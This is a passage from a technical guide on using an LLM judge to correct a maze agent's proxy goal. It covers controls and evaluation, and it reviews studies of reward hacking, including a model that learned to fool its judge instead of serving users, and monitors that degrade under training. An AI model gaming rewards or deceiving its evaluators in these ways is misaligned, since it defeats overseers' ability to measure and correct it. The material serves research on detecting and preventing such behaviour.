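If the judge also flags 20% of good paths in the other 98% of mazes, that penalty reduces a cheese-seeking mouse's reward there by 0.5 on average, half the reward for the cheese. The false alarms also add noise with a standard deviation of $2.5 \times \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 1$, as large as the reward for the cheese. This could slow learning enough to raise the tolerance and cancel the penalty's benefit.

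A stricter judge with $d = 0.65$ and $f = 0.05$ has the same difference of 0.6 and needs the same penalty, but the average loss falls to about 0.13 and the noise to about 0.54. Wong and colleagues recommend the opposite, a monitor that catches more exploits even though it raises more false alarms. Their advice suits an exploit available on every problem. When separating levels are rare, nearly all the false alarms fall on episodes from which the agent can learn nothing about the proxy, so a higher threshold is probably better. If a program can identify the separating levels, the designer can apply the penalty only there.

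These numbers are only a starting point, because $\varepsilon$ is unknown in advance and $d$ may fall during training. It makes sense to also try half and double the calculated penalty, with several seeds each, and to rescale the judge's reward before comparing weights. The designer also has to test the combined reward, since the NetHack agents that hallucinated their goal had learned from two rewards that were each harmless alone.

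## Testing which goal was learned and recognising failure

A mouse can earn a high combined reward without seeking the cheese. It may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, to wander more widely or to pursue a new proxy goal. The designer needs a test that the method could fail, with criteria fixed before training starts. For example, the repair might count as a success only if the retrained mouse reaches the cheese at least 10 percentage points more often than mice trained without the judge's information, and its success rate in the original mazes falls by no more than 2 points.

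### Measuring competence and goal separately

In the training levels, both goals lead to nearly the same behaviour, so the mouse's success rate there measures its competence. In levels that separate the goals, the designer should record whether the mouse reaches the cheese first, the corner first, or neither in time. If it reaches the corner first less often and the cheese first more often, its goal may have changed. If it reaches the corner first less often but fails to reach either more often, it has probably lost some skill.

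The separating levels in the final test must be new to both the judge and the reward model. The easiest way to ensure this is to generate three separate sets at the start: one for the rollouts that the judge labels, one for choosing the prompt, the weight and the stopping point, and one that stays unused until the end. Mazes from the same generator test only whether the reward carries over to similar mazes, so some test levels should differ in kind, such as mazes larger than any the judge saw.

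A program should score the test wherever it can compute the true outcome. The training judge is the worst choice, because the mouse has spent millions of steps learning to get high scores from it. If only a language model can score the results, the same version must score every agent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing the judge can change a score even if the responses stay the same.

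The test also needs several training runs for each method, since runs with different random seeds can end with different goals. Suppose success rates in separating levels vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

$$10 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points},$$

so a gain must be about 15 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. With twenty runs each, about 6 points is enough. Testing each mouse in thousands more mazes barely helps, because the variation lies between mice.

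### Controls

The retrained mouse differs from the original in several ways, and each control isolates one of them. All the mice start from the same partly trained network and train for the same number of further steps.

| Reward in the last phase | What the control tests |
|---|---|
| Environment reward $R$ alone | Whether extra training is enough to produce the gain |
| Reward model fitted to shuffled judgements | Whether any new reward would produce it, for example by making the mouse explore |
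| $R$ paid directly in separating levels | Whether the agent can learn the intended goal at all, and how much better it does without a judge |

Nait El Barj and Sautory reported neither the shuffled-label control nor direct training.

A reward model fitted to shuffled labels may give nearly constant rewards, which would disturb the mouse less than rewards from a model fitted to the real labels. To make the comparison fair, the designer should rescale both learned rewards to have the same spread within levels and mix them with $R$ at the same weight.

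Direct training must use different separating levels from the final test. If it fails, a better judge is unlikely to help, because the mazes may be unsolvable or the network may no longer detect the cheese. If it succeeds easily, the test may be too similar to the training data. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) compares language models trained on a benchmark's training questions with models trained on its test questions. The two did almost equally well, but the methods struggled when the researchers changed the type or difficulty of the questions. A mouse could likewise do well in new mazes from a familiar generator but fail in other kinds of maze.

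### A gain that comes from exploration

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how a repair could look successful although the judge's preferences contributed almost nothing.

| Reward in the last phase | Cheese reached, training mazes | Cheese reached, separating mazes | Took the cheese branch at the first fork | Steps taken when successful, relative to the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
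| $R$ alone | 99% | 40% | 31% | 1.2 |
| Judge-derived reward | 98% | 58% | 32% | 2.6 |
| Reward from shuffled judgements | 97% | 57% | 33% | 2.7 |
| $R$ in separating mazes | 99% | 93% | 91% | 1.1 |

The mouse trained on the real judgements gains 18 points in separating mazes, but the mouse trained on shuffled judgements gains 17, so the content of the judgements accounts for about 1 point at most, well within the noise. Someone who saw only the first two rows and the two columns for reaching the cheese would take this for a success, because the mouse improves in separating mazes and loses almost none of its competence.

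The other columns show where the gain comes from. The mouse trained on the judge's reward still usually turns towards the corner at the fork. When it reaches the cheese, it has taken more than twice as many steps as it needed. It has become more likely to wander after reaching the corner, and sometimes comes across the cheese that way. Wandering doesn't hurt its performance in the training mazes, because there it finds the cheese near the corner before it starts to wander.

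Direct training shows that the mazes are solvable and that the network can learn to seek the cheese. A stricter time limit would also have exposed the problem, since few of the wandering mouse's successes would fit within a limit of 1.5 times the shortest route. If the judge's preferences had changed the goal, the shuffled-label mouse would have stayed near 40%, and the retrained mouse would have chosen the cheese branch more often.

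### When training continues against a judge

A judge's scores can keep rising while the true quality of the behaviour falls. The best recent evidence comes from language models trained on open-ended tasks, where a judge scores each answer. Like the penalty experiments, this evidence concerns reward hacking, but it is relevant to any agent that trains against a judge for a long time.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then rescored the answers with a panel of judges not used in training. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 76–82% of decisions, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled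 off. The strong judge reduced the problem, but throughout training it gave credit for some criteria that the whole panel rejected.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made the divergence easier to see by deliberately building in the judge's bias. Their model, Qwen3-4B, received a score from an ordinary judge plus a bonus of 0.5 if its answer had a chosen superficial feature. They trained the model on the total but tracked the two parts separately. In six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, the total kept rising while the ordinary score fell or stalled. On a medical benchmark, the worst affected model scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus and 42.8 before any training.

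Features that already tended to accompany good answers were found sooner by the model. Three features that were about equally common in good and bad answers took 68 to 116 steps to become a problem, while two that were much less common in good answers than in bad ones took 460 and 478. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but proxy goals arise similarly, because training reinforces whatever accompanies success.

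### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that think for longer work better. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and used its scores to train smaller judges. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, and others gave a score immediately. They then trained language models against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

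| Judge used in training | Agreement with the large model before training | Outcome according to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the large model's examples | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the large model | 85.9 | Very high scores |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the large model | 89.3 | Very high scores |

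The agreement figures, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, hardly predict whether a judge leads to reward hacking. The judge with the highest agreement in the table did, and the one with the lowest did not, at least by the large model's scores. Larger judges that didn't reason delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

The reasoning judges' success was misleading, however. When Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of the high-scoring models, they found that it had consistently learned to fool the large model instead of doing what users asked. Rewriting the large model's instructions to target this behaviour did not stop it. The trained model also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative writing section of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

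The small judges learned from the large model's scores and reasoning and may have inherited its weaknesses, so the large model was not an independent check. GPT-4.1 took no part in the training and was still fooled, but OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the large model, so this doesn't show that an unrelated judge would share the weakness. A mouse has much less scope for this kind of deception than an agent that writes a commentary for the judge to read, because the mouse can only move and the judge sees only its path.

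### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Penalising an irrelevant feature that a judge favours can replace one problem with another, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a learned reward and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a designer who checked only that test and answer length would not have noticed the problem.

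A small calculation shows how this happens. Training often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $y$ is an answer and $R(y)$ its reward. Suppose that length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy and follow a joint normal distribution, with a correlation of −0.5 because short answers contain fewer qualifications. If the reward gives weight $w_L$ to length and $w_C$ to confidence, and $\beta = 1$, training shifts average confidence by

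$$w_C - 0.5\,w_L.$$

With $w_C = 0.2$ and no weight on length, confidence rises by 0.2. Adding a length penalty of $w_L = -1$ makes confidence rise by 0.7 instead, although the penalty applies only to length.

The same could happen to the mouse. If the designer penalises every path that ends in the top right corner, the mouse might learn to stop one square short of it. The corrected reward could still rank all the stored paths correctly, because none of them ends on that square.

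Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of examples can rule this out in general. They construct four starting policies for which the reward, the correction and every measurement on the fixed examples are identical. After training, the correction succeeds for the first policy, succeeds with a side effect for the second, moves the bias to a different feature for the third, and overcorrects for the fourth. Even knowing the true reward of every fixed example wouldn't reveal which outcome to expect.

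To distinguish them, the designer should compare the true success of agents trained with and without the correction, and also measure features that the correction didn't target, such as where the mouse stops and how long it wanders. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with all the necessary measurements. Even a complete comparison can miss differences in features that nobody thought to measure.

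### Watching for exploitation during training

A second judge kept out of training can give an early warning of failure, but the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that training is working. In the penalty experiments by Wong and colleagues, judges that took no part in training also lost accuracy. The preliminary experiments in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* included a different kind of monitor, a probe that looked for deception in the trained model's internal activations. Training against a language model monitor sometimes degraded the probe, and training against the probe sometimes degraded the language model monitor. Ground truth on even a small sample of separating levels is therefore more useful than another judge.

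The designer should also keep the results for each level, because averages can hide failures on individual levels. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) compared successive checkpoints of small language models and recorded whether the training reward and the scores from two outside judges moved in the same direction. In 3 of 12 settings, reward hacking appeared on individual prompts but not in the averages.

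Some of those cases may be noise. In the setting with the most apparent hacking, the reward and the main judge's score both changed in 120 cases. Both rose in 26, both fell in 27, the reward rose while the score fell in 37, and the reward fell while the score rose in 30. Random changes would give about 30 of each. A single level where the reward rises and quality falls is a reason to look at the trajectories, but only a repeated pattern is evidence of exploitation.

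Automatic detectors also need independent evidence. The Evaluator Stress Test is credited with 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. But the first version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports those figures for a combination of six detectors. One compares the training reward with the true objective, and another flags a drop in the correlation between them. Others look for unusual actions, implausible scores or tampering with the reward.

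Performance on new tasks could be worse than these figures, because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds by cross-validation on the same labelled episodes. The paper is also inconsistent about the data. One passage describes all 2,156 episodes as free of hacking, which would make recall impossible to calculate.

The larger difficulty in detecting a proxy goal is that a corner-seeking mouse looks normal in training. Its reward matches the true objective, its actions are typical and nobody has tampered with anything. A detector could find the problem only in levels where the proxy and the true objective lead to different behaviour, and if the true objective is available there, a direct test is simpler.

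Comparing early and late behaviour is more promising for spotting a new fault after the judge's reward is introduced. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave a language model agent the training logs from their six hacked runs, without the separate scores. The best version's estimate of when the hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately failed to detect the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

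### Predicting which weakness matters

A designer can also look for weaknesses in the judge before training. *RubricRobustness* tests automatic graders on damaged versions of answers they have already scored, with statements reversed, parts removed and irrelevant text added. For a mouse, the designer can move the cheese off a successful path, cut the path short, or add a pointless detour, and see whether the judge's score changes as it should.

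This kind of test often finds several faults, and the agent may never exploit most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose ranking them by *exposure*, the number of wrongly rewarded attempts to expect in each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f.$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts per step, $p$ is the share of attempts in which the starting policy shows the faulty behaviour, and $f$ is the probability that the judge wrongly approves it. Suppose a mouse makes 256 attempts per step. If it seeks the corner in 90% of them and the judge wrongly approves 4% of those paths, the exposure is about 9.2. If it stops in a dead end near the cheese in 3% of attempts and the judge approves half of those, the exposure is 3.8, so the 4% error rate is the more urgent problem.

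Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model against seven judges in 36 main runs. The model exploited the judge in 12 runs, each time starting with the fault that had the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted that first fault in only 6 of the 12. However, they had first fine-tuned the model to produce the faulty answers, which it otherwise almost never did. Without this fine-tuning, it exploited no faults within 300 training steps.

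Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. In a group of eight attempts, GRPO gives an approved attempt an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one approved, but only about 0.5 if six are approved. Separating mazes are hard for a corner-seeking mouse, so an occasional mistaken approval could have a large effect if the designer trains the mouse on them with GRPO.

Errors that give unearned approval seem to be the most dangerous. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) suggests studying them where the exact reward is available, by building several faulty versions of it, each with one known defect, and measuring before training how far each version differs from the exact reward. A maze simulator would suit this well, since a program can compute the correct verdict and introduce any error the designer wants to test.

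### Limiting drift and smoothing the reward

The usual protection against exploiting a judge is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's action probabilities move further from those of a reference policy. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty didn't prevent reward hacking by models trained with non-reasoning judges.

The penalty also tends to preserve a proxy goal, because the reference policy is normally the mouse that seeks the corner. Suppose that mouse takes the cheese branch at a fork 5% of the time, and the combined reward is 1 higher on that branch. The formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of taking the cheese branch by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the mouse ends up taking it more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, but only 28% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. The designer should keep the penalty weak and stop training when success on the tuning levels starts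 to fall.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take a different approach. A judge's mistakes often create narrow peaks, where a slight change in behaviour earns a much higher score although the true quality hardly changes. If $J(\phi)$ is the expected reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$, they train it to maximise

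$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2.$$

The second term penalises steep slopes, so training favours regions where small changes to the policy make little difference to its reward. The researchers estimate this term's effect by calculating the gradient, taking a tiny step along it and calculating the gradient again.

In one experiment, a small language model was trained to solve maths problems, with its answers scored by a judge that had the correct ones. Under ordinary training, the gradient suddenly grew as the model began to exploit the judge and the model's true success rate collapsed. Regularisation prevented the collapse. Ackermann and colleagues report that it did better than a KL penalty across their experiments. They acknowledge that their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses discrete words, and that it doesn't exclude regions that are flat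 but wrong.

A proxy goal may well lie in a region where small changes to the policy barely affect reward. A mouse that has learned to seek the corner usually still seeks it after such changes, and its reward in the training mazes stays almost the same. Gradient regularisation could therefore stop the mouse from exploiting a quirk of the judge without correcting its proxy goal. The size of the gradient is still worth recording, because this takes little compute and a sudden increase is a warning sign.

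### From symptoms to causes

Several faults look alike if the designer sees only the training reward. To tell them apart, the designer needs the judge-derived reward, the environment reward and the true outcomes in levels where the proxy and intended goals require different actions. If a bad path earns a high learned reward, the designer can send it back to the judge to find out whether the judge or the reward model made the mistake.

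| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour hardly changes, and its rollouts in each level earn nearly the same $R_J$ | Uninformative reward | Measure the spread of $R_J$ within levels, then add levels that separate the goals |
| $R_J$ rises while true success in separating levels stalls or falls | Judge error, or a reward model that misrepresents the judge | Have the judge and a program rescore the failed paths with the highest $R_J$ |
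| $R_J$ clearly favours the intended goal, but the agent keeps pursuing the proxy | Weight too low | Compare how much each reward differs between the two behaviours, then double the weight |
| $R_J$ rises, but the agent earns less environment reward in the training levels | Weight too high | Halve the weight and look for false alarms on good paths |
| The agent abandons the old proxy but still misses the intended goal, although it moves skilfully | New proxy goal | Change one feature of the levels at a time and see what the agent follows |
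| The agent gets stuck or runs out of time, even in the original levels | Lost competence | Test earlier checkpoints, then resume from the last competent one with a larger KL penalty that keeps the policy close to it |
| The agent succeeds more often but by long routes, and shuffled judgements give the same gain | Extra exploration | Tighten the time limit and record the first choice at each fork |
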